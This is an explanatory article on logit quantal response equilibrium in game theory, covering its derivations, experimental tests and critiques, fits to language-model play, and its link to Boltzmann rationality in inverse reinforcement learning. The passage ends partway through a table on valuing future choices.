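# Logit quantal response equilibrium and Boltzmann rationality

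## The logit choice rule and the equilibrium built on it

Logit quantal response equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory. It predicts how people will act when each person's payoff depends on what the others do. Players are assumed to choose better actions more often than worse ones and to correctly anticipate how likely the others are to make errors. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) by building a statistical model of individual choice into a theory of strategic play. With only one player, the concept reduces to the choice model, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality and use to infer people's preferences from their actions.

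A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A player who randomizes over actions plays a mixed strategy. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, given the probabilities of the other players' actions. In a Nash equilibrium each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player could earn more by changing only their own strategy. An action that earns a cent less than the best one therefore has probability zero, just like an action that earns a thousand dollars less.

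### From noisy comparisons to the logit rule

Psychologists began studying how error rates depend on the difference between options long before game theorists did. The models of Louis Thurstone (1927) and R. Duncan Luce (1959) grew out of experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) recounts that subjects seldom erred when one signal was much stronger, but that their accuracy fell towards one half as the gap closed. Thurstone proposed that a person perceives the true intensity plus a random disturbance, which can easily make the weaker signal seem stronger when the difference is small.

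Luce started from the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which adding or removing other options does not change the odds of choosing one option over another. Under IIA, someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee when only those two are on offer still does so when juice is added. The axiom implies that every option has a positive weight and that the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total weight.

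The simplest way to bring in payoffs is to let the payoff itself be the weight. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out two drawbacks. Negative payoffs make no sense as weights, and adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities, although it changes nothing of strategic importance. Payoffs of 1 and 2 give the worse option a probability of one third; payoffs of 11 and 12 give it almost one half. Exponential weights cure both problems and make room for a noise parameter. The result is the logit rule, also called softmax:

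$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, u(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda\, u(b))}$$

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and λ is the precision, which many AI papers write as β. With two actions, the probability of choosing one of them is 1/(1 + exp(−λd)), a logistic function of d, its expected payoff minus the other's. If d = 1, this probability is 0.55 at λ = 0.2, 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.993 at λ = 5.

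### Three derivations

Many functions turn higher payoffs into higher probabilities, and IIA alone does not single out the exponential, since the weights could still depend on payoffs in any number of ways. Suppose that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their payoffs, and write ψ(d) for the odds in favor of an action that pays d more. Given three actions, the odds of the first over the second, times the odds of the second over the third, must equal the odds of the first over the third. Hence ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better actions are always more likely, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(λd) with λ > 0. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), an axiomatic treatment, gives this proof and traces it to Luce's book. The argument needs at least three actions, because with two, IIA rules nothing out and other S-shaped curves also meet the conditions.

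Another derivation returns to Thurstone's picture, in which a person sees each action's payoff plus a random shock, u(a) + ε(a)/λ, and takes the action that looks best. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail and cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−x)). The difference between two shocks then follows a logistic distribution, and the choice probabilities are exactly logit. Normally distributed shocks produce the probit rule, whose curve is very similar. The shocks may represent errors of perception, or tastes and circumstances that the observer cannot see. The choice probabilities are the same under both readings, but under the second the chooser makes no mistakes and the apparent noise reflects only the observer's ignorance.

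The remaining derivation makes precision costly. Let a person choose the probabilities p(a) themselves, so as to maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

H is Shannon's entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives log p(a) = λu(a) plus a constant, which is the logit rule again. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, credit this derivation to Dale Stahl in 1990 and Jörgen Weibull and colleagues in 2007, and remark that entropy is a somewhat arbitrary choice of cost.

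Pitis tries to remove that arbitrariness by adding an axiom that the probability of choosing an action may depend only on how much value the set of options would lose without it. This axiom, the earlier premises, and the condition that improving an option never lowers the value of the set together require the entropy term. The value of the set is then (1/λ) log Σ exp(λu(a)), which equals the expected payoff plus H/λ. Pitis concedes that the axiom is strong, and offers the system as a standard for designing agents, not as a description of people.

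These derivations of the formula are less independent than they look, although Pitis counts their agreement as evidence of the formula's importance. Pitis cites John Yellott's (1977) result that, with three or more options and independent and identically distributed shocks, only Gumbel shocks produce choices that satisfy IIA. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 2015 that, within a broad class of similar cost terms, only Shannon's entropy produces such choices. The argument for the exponential therefore depends largely on IIA, which is known to fail when some options are near-copies of others.

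### What choices reveal about precision

None of these derivations fixes λ. Precision and payoff enter the rule only as a product, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. A person who chooses one option over another 73 percent of the time may face a payoff gap of 1 with λ = 1, or a gap of 10 with λ = 0.1, and observing more choices of this kind can't distinguish the two cases. As Pitis puts it, any claim about the right precision is empty until someone fixes the scale of the payoffs.

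Laboratory experimenters can fix the payoff scale because they set the payoffs in money. λ then has a unit, such as 1/cent, and comparing estimates across experiments requires a common currency. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, notes that McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs of the experiments they studied into 1982 US cents. An observer who does not know the payoffs can recover only the product of λ and the payoffs, up to an added constant, because a constant added to every payoff cancels out of the rule.

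The same feature also implies that a person with a fixed λ will choose the best option more often as the stakes rise, which is not obviously correct. Goeree and colleagues object in their 2005 paper that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. For positive payoffs, they suggest a power rule, also due to Luce, that weights each action a by u(a) raised to the power λ. Choices then depend on the ratios of payoffs, so multiplying all the stakes by ten doesn't change the choice probabilities.

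### The equilibrium as a fixed point

For a single chooser, the payoffs in the logit rule are simply given. In a game they depend on the other players' probabilities, which depend in turn on the first player's. A quantal response is any smoothed best response that gives every action some probability and better actions more. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player's strategy is a quantal response to the others' actual strategies. The logit version requires, for every player i and every action a,

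$$\sigma_i(a) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, u_i(a, \sigma_{-i}))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda\, u_i(b, \sigma_{-i}))}$$

where σᵢ(a) is the probability with which player i chooses a, and σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everybody else.

The equilibrium oddly assumes that players cannot reliably pick the better of two actions, yet know exactly how often everyone else will fail to. The payoff-shock interpretation makes this less strange, because each player privately sees their own shocks, maximizes perfectly, and knows only the distribution of everyone else's shocks. John Harsanyi had analyzed games with such private shocks in 1973, but he let the shocks shrink to zero to justify Nash equilibrium, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey kept them at full size.

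A logit QRE always exists. The right-hand side of the formula continuously maps any profile of mixed strategies to another such profile. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one profile unchanged, and that profile is a logit QRE. When there is only one probability to determine, the theorem reduces to the fact that a continuous curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge must cross the diagonal.

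A game can have more than one logit equilibrium. The 2018 primer by Goeree and colleagues gives an example in which two people each choose high or low effort, and the lower of the two efforts determines what both receive. In this example, high effort gives an expected payoff p − 0.4 higher than low effort when the other player chooses high with probability p. There are three Nash equilibria, at p = 0, p = 0.4 and p = 1. The logit condition is p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(p − 0.4))). At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and p is one half. The only solution is about 0.53 at λ = 1 and about 0.87 at λ = 4. Two more solutions appear once λ passes roughly 6.9, and at λ = 10 the equilibria are near 0.02, 0.33 and 0.997.

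As λ goes to infinity, every convergent sequence of logit equilibria approaches a Nash equilibrium. An action whose expected payoff is g below that of the best action is chosen exp(−λg) times as often. For any fixed gap g > 0, this ratio goes to zero, so only best responses have positive probability in the limit. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, in general, only some Nash equilibria are limits of this kind.

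They also found a way to select one Nash equilibrium. When λ is small enough, the logit equilibrium is unique and close to uniform play. Following that solution continuously as λ changes traces what Friedman and Mauersberger call the principal branch. In generic games (all but a negligible set of exceptional payoffs), the branch ends at exactly one Nash equilibrium. In the effort game, the probability of high effort rises along the branch from 0.5 through 0.53 and 0.87 to 1, so the method selects high effort. Turocy (2005), in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, proved that in two-player games with two actions each, the branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium where both players choose the action that does better against an opponent who plays each action with equal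 probability, as everyone does at λ = 0.

Gambit, a software package for game theory, computes the branch numerically. Its documentation traces the branch for a game in which one player has three actions and the other has two. At the start of the trace, each player chooses all their actions with equal probability. By the time λ reaches about one million, the first player chooses the first action with a probability indistinguishable from 1. The program measures its steps by distance along the curve rather than by increases in λ, because a small change in λ sometimes changes the probabilities sharply.

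### Matching pennies with one large prize

A game from the 2018 primer shows how much the logit equilibrium can differ from Nash play. Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ, and Row's payoff is much higher for one match than for the other. Each cell lists Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Write Top for the probability that Row chooses Top, and Right for the probability that Column chooses Right. Top earns Row 10 − 9·Right on average and Bottom earns 1 + Right, a difference of 9 − 10·Right. For Column, Right earns 2·Top − 1 more than Left. In the Nash equilibrium both differences are zero, so Top is 0.5 and Right is 0.9. The logit equilibrium solves

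Top = logistic(λ(9 − 10·Right)) and Right = logistic(λ(2·Top − 1)),

where logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The equations have no closed-form solution, but numerical ones are easy to find:

| λ | Top | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.687 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.883 |
| 20 | 0.555 | 0.899 |
| Nash | 0.500 | 0.900 |

The path from uniform play to Nash play is far from straight. While Column is still close to even chances, Top pays Row about 4 more than Bottom, whereas Column never has more than 1 at stake, so Row moves away from even chances first. As λ rises, Column responds more strongly to Row's lean towards Top and plays Right more often, until Top pays Row barely more than Bottom. Row's lean never quite disappears at a finite λ, because Column will choose Right nine times in ten only if Right pays more, which requires Row to play Top more than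 half the time. Odds of nine to one require λ(2·Top − 1) to equal log 9, or about 2.2, so for large λ the probability of Top is close to 0.5 + 1.1/λ.

The example also supports a warning in Turocy's notebook against finding equilibria by fixed-point iteration, which feeds each round of responses back into the formula. This works at λ = 1, but at λ = 5 each round multiplies a small deviation from the solution by about eleven, and the iteration never converges.

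If Row's prize is an arbitrary amount X above 1 instead of 10, Top's advantage becomes X(1 − Right) − 1. In Nash equilibrium, a larger X changes only Column's behavior. Right must equal 1 − 1/X to keep Row indifferent, while Top stays at one half because Column's payoffs have not changed and that probability still keeps Column indifferent. In laboratory experiments, however, players choose Top more often when the prize is large.

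In a logit equilibrium, Row must respond to a change in X. When X is 2, the game is symmetric and both players choose evenly at every λ. When X is 10 and λ is 1, Row chooses Top with probability 0.894. Goeree and colleagues proved in 2005 that the direction of this effect does not depend on the logit form. Suppose that X rose and Row chose Top no more often than before. Column, who responds only to Row's frequencies, would then choose Right no more often. Top would therefore be more attractive to Row than before, so Row would choose it more often, which contradicts the supposition. Column's response dampens the own-payoff effect but cannot reverse it. The argument assumes only that each player chooses an action more often when its payoff rises relative to the alternative.

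The effect requires noise that depends on payoffs. Game theorists had modeled mistakes before, notably Reinhard Selten, whose players "tremble": with a small probability they do something other than what they intended. Selten let this probability go to zero and used the trembles to rule out fragile equilibria. In the simplest version, a ruinous mistake is as likely as a trivial one. If both players of matching pennies have a 10 percent chance of picking an action at random and otherwise choose optimally, they can adjust their intended choices to offset the trembles, and the overall frequencies stay at exactly 0.5 and 0.9. Under the logit rule, the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with the payoff lost, which lets Row's prize affect Row's behavior.

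### Games played in stages

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, extended the theory to games that unfold over time, where a player who errs now may well err later. Their agent quantal response equilibrium treats each decision point as if a separate agent of the player controlled it. Each agent follows the quantal response rule and calculates the payoff of each action from the error-prone choices that all players, including the one it acts for, will make afterwards.

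When players observe every earlier move, the calculation starts at the last move and works backwards. For example, suppose one person with λ = 1 can stop and receive 1, or continue and then choose between 2 and 0. At the second step this person takes the 2 with probability 0.88, so continuing is worth 1.76 on average. The probability of continuing at the first step is therefore 0.68. Someone with the same λ who did not foresee the possible error at the second step would value continuing at 2 and continue with probability 0.73.

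In the logit version, the limits as λ grows are sequential equilibria, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium in which every player acts sensibly at every point of the game, even points that play should never reach. Generic games again have a unique selection. Because of the noise, every move has positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines players' beliefs everywhere, whereas ordinary theory needs a separate assumption about what they would believe after a move with probability zero.

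Applying the logit rule to whole plans gives a different answer. The person in the example has three plans: stop, continue and take 2, or continue and take 0. Logit choice among them gives a 0.76 probability of continuing. The valuation that Pitis derives gives the same probability because it values the second step at log(e² + e⁰), or 2.13. This exceeds the expected payoff of 1.76 by the entropy term. Under those axioms, having a choice is worth something in itself, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey's players count only the payoffs to come. Listing "stop" twice, once for each thing the person would have done after continuing, lowers the probability of continuing to 0.61, because under IIA a duplicate counts as a separate option.

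Working with whole plans also becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the size of the game. In *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Hou (2026) avoids listing them by assigning probabilities to sequences of a player's own actions, whose number grows only linearly with the number of decision points. Hou then follows a path of logit equilibria, expressed in terms of these sequences, to a Nash equilibrium.

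## What the equilibrium predicts about human players, and how far it can be tested

The theory does not supply a value for λ, so experimenters estimate it, usually by maximum likelihood. For each candidate λ, they compute the equilibrium and then the probability that players following it would make the observed choices. The estimate is the λ that makes this probability highest. Suppose that in the matching pennies game with a prize of 10, Row players chose Top in 70 of 100 rounds and Column players chose Right in 80. The logarithm of the probability is −138.6 at λ = 0, −128.4 at λ = 1, −114.0 at λ = 5 and −119.9 at λ = 20. The estimate is a little over 4.

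Nash equilibrium scores −123.8 on the same data. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that adding a free noise parameter to Nash equilibrium is bound to improve the fit, so only the size of the improvement is informative. They add that researchers seldom test the fit formally and often judge it by eye.

### Matching pennies, prices and centipedes

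In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues fit a single λ to laboratory data from two versions of matching pennies, with prizes of 10 and 10/9. When the prize was 10, Row players chose Top significantly more often than the Nash rate of 0.5, and Column players chose Right significantly less often than the Nash rate of 0.9. The fitted equilibrium departs from Nash in the same directions but does not match the observed frequencies exactly. In a 2003 study of an asymmetric matching pennies game, the mismatch was serious enough that the same three economists rejected QRE with independent and identically distributed shocks, and they could fit the data only by adding a parameter for risk aversion.

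An experiment on price competition by Monica Capra and colleagues is a harder test, because they took λ from a different game. Two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit. The other had to match the lower price and sold a fraction α of a unit, where α was 0.2 in one treatment and 0.8 in the other. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so in both treatments the only Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge 60.

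| | Nash price | Logit QRE average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 60 | 78 | about 69 |
| α = 0.8 | 60 | 128 | 121 |

The logit predictions use λ = 0.12, which Capra's group had estimated from an earlier experiment with the same subject pool. When α is 0.8, the seller with the higher price loses only a fifth of the sale, so pricing too high reduces profit only slightly. Some sellers do price too high, which raises the price that others can profitably charge, and the errors reinforce each other. The predicted average price is therefore above the midpoint of the range, which is the average that purely random pricing would produce. The logit prediction is closer to the data than the Nash price only in this treatment. In the more competitive treatment, the two are about equally close.

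The centipede game tests the version of the theory for games played in stages. Two players take turns to either take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot and leaves the larger share for the other player to take. In the four-move game that McKelvey and Palfrey ran in 1992, taking at the first move paid 40 cents to the taker and 10 to the other. Taking at the last move paid 320 and 80, while a final pass left the player who made it with 160. Reasoning backwards from the end, each player should take at once. Few did:

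| Rate of taking at move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves, observed | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.75 | | |
| Four moves, fitted | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 | | |
| Six moves, observed | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Six moves, fitted | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The fitted rates come from the primer by Goeree and colleagues, who used Luce's power rule with an exponent of 1.16 instead of the logit rule. Taking becomes more common towards the end in both the data and the fit, but the fitted rate is much too low at the next-to-last move, at 37 percent, when players took 64 and 73 percent of the time.

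The choice of rule matters because payoffs double with every pass. Under the logit rule, this has the same effect as doubling λ, so players should choose the better-paying move much more consistently later in the game. At the last move of the four-move game, taking pays 160 cents more than passing, and a take rate of 75 percent implies a λ of about 0.007 with payoffs in cents. At the last move of the six-move game, the gap is 640 cents, and the same λ predicts a take rate of 99 percent, but the observed rate was 85 percent. The power rule predicts the same rate in both games because taking pays twice as much as passing in each. The players responded to the higher stakes, but much less than a constant λ implies under the logit rule.

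### Can QRE fit anything?

Haile and colleagues proved that QRE in its general form can fit any frequencies of play in which every action occurs, in any finite game with simultaneous moves. A close fit is therefore poor evidence for the general theory. The general definition requires payoff shocks to average zero, but it allows one player's shocks to different actions to depend on each other or follow different distributions. Any such frequencies are a QRE for some shocks that are independent across actions but not identically distributed, and also for some that are identically distributed but not independent.

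Goeree and colleagues give a simple version of the construction for two actions in their 2005 paper. Suppose one action pays 1, the other pays 2, and someone chooses the worse one 95 percent of the time. The better action gets no shock, and the worse action gets a shock of +2 with probability 0.95 and −38 otherwise, which averages zero. The worse action then looks better exactly 95 percent of the time.

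The shocks can instead have identical distributions. In this version, the better action's shock is uniform between −20 and 20, and the worse action's shock is the same number plus 2, with 40 subtracted if the sum exceeds 20. Both shocks are then uniform over the same range, but the worse action's shock is higher by 2 in 95 percent of cases.

The same argument extends from one chooser to a game. The observed frequencies fix every player's expected payoffs, so one can choose shocks for each player separately that make the observed play an equilibrium. Observing more rounds of the same game does not help, and if the payoffs are also unknown, the choices carry no information about them. Haile and colleagues present this as a problem for testing QRE, not as an objection to the idea itself.

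In reply, Goeree and colleagues proposed a restricted version called regular QRE. It requires that every action has positive probability, that choice probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, that an action becomes more likely when its expected payoff rises, and that actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones. Independent and identically distributed payoff shocks that can take any value produce choice probabilities that meet all four conditions, whether or not those probabilities follow the logit rule.

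In matching pennies with a prize of 10, these conditions allow only a fifth of all possible outcomes. For better actions to be more likely, the probability of Top must be above 0.5 and the probability of Right must be between 0.5 and 0.9. In a similar game in the 2005 paper, a sixth of outcomes are allowed. If both players must also follow the logit rule with the same λ, the allowed outcomes shrink from a region to a curve.

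Goeree and colleagues concede that plausible shocks can break the requirement that better actions are always more likely to be chosen. Suppose that three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and that the shocks to the worst option are normal with a variance of 10, while the other two have almost none. People will then choose the worst option about a quarter of the time and almost never choose the middle one. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such behavior.

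The conditions exclude more outcomes in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives the higher payoff, they allow any rate of cooperation below one half. Haile and colleagues discuss a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper in which each player has three actions. Above a certain λ, players almost never choose one of the actions, and the logit equilibrium can match nearly any split between the other two that gives the better one at least half. Haile and colleagues advise researchers to compute the range of outcomes that QRE allows in a game before drawing conclusions from a good fit.

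QRE rules out more patterns of behaviour when the same λ must fit several treatments. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group receives 0.8 if at least one person volunteers, and volunteering costs 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people volunteer so much less in larger groups that the chance of having no volunteer rises from 12.5 percent in groups of three to 22 percent in groups of twelve. Under the logit rule, each person's chance of volunteering at a fixed λ stays above some minimum, because volunteering never leaves a player more than 0.2 worse off than not volunteering. The chance of having no volunteer therefore eventually falls towards zero as groups grow. In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith, it fell steadily as groups grew from three to twelve. This result agrees with QRE, which could have failed the test because no λ fits a chance that keeps rising indefinitely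 with group size.

### Does λ stay the same?

This defense of QRE works only if researchers hold λ fixed across treatments. Goeree and colleagues describe that as the norm, but Haile and colleagues report that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each treatment. They also collect evidence that a fixed λ often fails. In a study of auctions, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey themselves rejected the hypothesis that the distribution of shocks was constant. Colin Camerer and colleagues found that a fixed λ predicted poorly across the games they analyzed, and suggested that the noise varies with the scale of the payoffs. Other researchers, including McKelvey and Palfrey, found that the best λ changed as players gained experience. When McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber required both players of a matching pennies game to have the same λ, the model failed to fit.

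No simple correction to the logit rule fits all the evidence on stakes. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which choices became no less variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred, which favors the power rule. But in centipede games with potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, players took more often than at lower stakes, as the logit rule implies and the power rule does not.

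People also differ. In the volunteer experiment, the variance of individual volunteering rates was about ten times what identical players would produce by chance. A model with a single λ fitted the average rates reasonably well but could not account for this spread until the experimenters added two more parameters.

λ is therefore hard to regard as a trait that people carry from one game to the next. Capra's price experiment is the best case for carrying an estimate over, but it used the same subject pool and the same way of matching players as the earlier game. Even the primer says that there is no reason in advance to expect a λ from one experiment to predict well in another with different subjects and different payment.

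Haile and colleagues propose tests that do not rely on the logit formula. One compares two games that differ only in payoffs. The researcher measures each action's expected payoff relative to the average across the player's actions, then ranks the actions by how much this relative payoff rises from the first game to the second. If the shocks have the same distribution in both games, players must choose the top-ranked action at least as often in the second game as in the first, the top two combined at least as often, and so on down the list. The test works for any shock distribution, but it assumes that the distribution does not change with the payoffs, and the experiments on stakes call that assumption into question.

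### Rival models of noisy play

Level-k models drop the assumption that players correctly anticipate each other's errors. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, each player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels.

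In the price experiment, level-1 sellers would charge 133 when α is 0.8 and 90 when it is 0.2, and higher levels would charge only slightly less. The first-round average in the competitive treatment was 88, almost exactly the level-k prediction. Prices then fell as sellers undercut each other, which level-k models cannot explain. Goeree and colleagues conclude that level-k thinking suits games that people play once, while QRE suits games they have had time to learn. They also show that if level-1 sellers respond by the logit rule instead of perfectly, level-2 sellers respond to them in the same way, and so on, the sequence of price distributions converges to the QRE when α is 0.8.

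QRE has nevertheless become a standard point of comparison. Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote that it almost always explains the direction in which people depart from Nash, and Friedman and Mauersberger note that it is often the benchmark for other theories. Most of these comparisons are between QRE and Nash equilibrium, which is a weak opponent. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, set up a harder contest. They ran 12 games in which the only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with 108 groups of eight people who each played 200 rounds against randomly chosen opponents. They compared Nash and QRE with three other theories:

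- In action-sampling equilibrium, players remember seven of their opponents' past actions and choose the best response to that sample.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare six past payoffs from each of their own actions.
- In impulse balance equilibrium, players feel drawn towards whichever action would have paid more in the last round, with losses counting double, and the pulls in the two directions balance.

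QRE had to use one λ for all 12 games. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash, but their calculations contained errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree corrected these in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment* (2011) and found that Nash fitted clearly worst and the other four about equally well. They also argued that impulse balance did well because it gives losses double weight. In data from earlier experiments, the other non-Nash theories did better than impulse balance once they too included loss aversion.

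Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, but disputed the tie. With a different statistical test, both sampling theories fitted significantly better than QRE over all the games, and no comparison with these three rivals favored QRE. They argued that the loss-aversion result came from a single game, and that adding loss aversion to QRE made no significant difference over their own 12 games. They also objected that estimates of λ had ranged from 0 to 3.62 across a few very simple games. The same objection applies to the sampling theories, since the best sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12. The corrected results clearly support payoff-sensitive noise over perfect maximization, but they don't show that the logit equilibrium is the right account of that noise, since models in which people maximize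 against small samples of experience fit at least as well.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, studied the same 12 games using a theory that lets players' actions be correlated. It builds on correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody expects to gain by disobeying. Their theory allows some expected gain from disobeying, up to a limit called the slack. Among the joint distributions of play that meet this condition, it selects the one with the highest entropy.

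The average mismatch with human play, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for a perfect fit), was 0.0040 for correlated QRE and 0.0093 for logit QRE. Much of this improvement comes from extra parameters. Correlated QRE has a separate slack for every action of every player, so it has four in a game with two players and two actions each, while logit QRE has one parameter, λ. The joint frequencies in such a game contain only three independent numbers, and the researchers measured the fit on the same data they used to set the parameters. A version of correlated QRE with a single slack had an average mismatch of 0.0072, which is better than logit QRE with the same number of parameters but only about 40 percent of the full version's improvement.

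### Language models as players

Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 one-shot decisions in these games from six of OpenAI's GPT-5 series models. Logit QRE described them poorly. Its average mismatch was 0.243 when models played each other, about 26 times the figure for humans, even though λ could take a different value for each game and pair of models. Correlated QRE reduced this mismatch by only 3 percent. In games with three to seven actions per player, correlated QRE did better in 111 of 147 comparisons and logit QRE in 24, while the other 12 were undecided. Correlated QRE also did better in all 56 comparisons in a game with three players. It had between six and fourteen slacks in these larger games.

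Logit QRE had an 11 percent smaller mismatch than maximizing entropy for games between humans and models. No human played against a model in these games. The researchers multiplied each side's separate action frequencies, which makes the actions independent by construction, as logit QRE assumes. Logit QRE also tended to do better when models nearly always played the same action, because a very high λ reproduces such play, while maximizing entropy spreads probability over other actions.

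A fitted λ can be a misleading measure of how rationally a language model plays. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives an example from a bluffing game in which each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. In the first release of the study, a limit on output length made some models return empty answers, which the software recorded as claims of 1. This affected 1,274 of the 1,280 answers from the model Kimi K2, so its λ reflected the software's default claim rather than the model's play.

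The corrected estimates of λ range from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini. Pechon-Elkins and Chun do not interpret them as degrees of rationality. Their formula uses different payoffs from the game the models played, and it substitutes a fixed rule of thumb for each model's beliefs about its opponent. The models also sampled their words at a temperature of 1. Because temperature is the inverse of a softmax precision, researchers cannot use λ to separate a model's preferences from the way its provider generates text. On held-out data, assuming that each model bluffs at its own constant rate predicted choices at least as well as QRE. When the researchers described the same game in more formal or more minimal terms, Claude Haiku's bluffing rate with low numbers stayed near 59 percent, while that of GPT-4o-mini, the model with the highest λ, rose from 8 percent to about 66 percent.

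## Boltzmann rationality and Bradley–Terry: the same rule for a single chooser

A logit QRE with one player is Boltzmann rationality, because without opponents the equilibrium formula reduces to the logit rule and has exactly one solution. In a game with more players, a logit QRE is a set of strategies in which each player is Boltzmann-rational given the others' actual strategies.

The single-player rule is older than QRE, although QRE contains it. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952 and Luce published his axiom in 1959, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey's first paper on QRE appeared in 1995. AI researchers could still have learned the rule from game theorists, but there is no sign of this in their early papers.

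Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose an exponential formula because it makes better actions more likely and is "easy to reason with", and they likened it to the Boltzmann distribution of physics. They do not cite McKelvey and Palfrey, Luce, or the economist Daniel McFadden, who developed logit models of economic choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy and do not cite QRE or Luce. The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used a softmax of expected value and do not cite McKelvey and Palfrey, Luce or McFadden.

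Later AI papers that discuss the rule's origins credit Luce. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann model to his axiom, and Pitis lists ten earlier derivations and motivations from several fields without mentioning QRE. Reference lists can't rule out indirect influence, but the evidence suggests that QRE and Boltzmann rationality developed independently of each other from older work on individual choice.

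### Inverting the rule

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. The logit rule gives the probability of an action for any supposed reward function R, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_t \frac{\exp(\lambda\, Q_R(s_t, a_t))}{\sum_b \exp(\lambda\, Q_R(s_t, b))}$$

P(R) is the observer's prior belief in R, and Q_R(s, a) is the value under R of taking action a in situation s, including later rewards.

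Suppose a walker wants to reach either a café on the left or a park on the right, and each step toward the goal is worth 1 more than a step away from it. An observer who initially considers the two goals equally likely and assumes λ = 1 gives the café a probability of 0.73 after one step to the left and 0.95 after three. At λ = 0.1, three steps raise the probability only to 0.57, because such an erratic walker might well go left by accident. The assumed precision λ therefore determines how much the observer learns from each action.

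Ramachandran and Amir infer a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single reward function, because a typical set of observations fits many of them. Their λ represents the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well.

Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had already inverted a probabilistic model of rational action to explain how people interpret each other's actions. In one experiment in their 2009 paper, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings closely followed the Bayesian calculation. This is evidence that people interpret others as roughly Boltzmann-rational, but not that people behave that way.

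### Three ways to value the future

When actions lead to further choices, the logit rule needs a value for those choices, and AI researchers have used three. Suppose A pays 1 and ends the task, while B leads to a second choice between 1 and 0. At λ = 1:

| How the person values the second choice | Value of B | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| As if they will choose optimally | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| By their own noisy choices | 0.73 | 0.57 |
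| By their noisy choices plus an entropy bonus | 1.31 | 0.42 |

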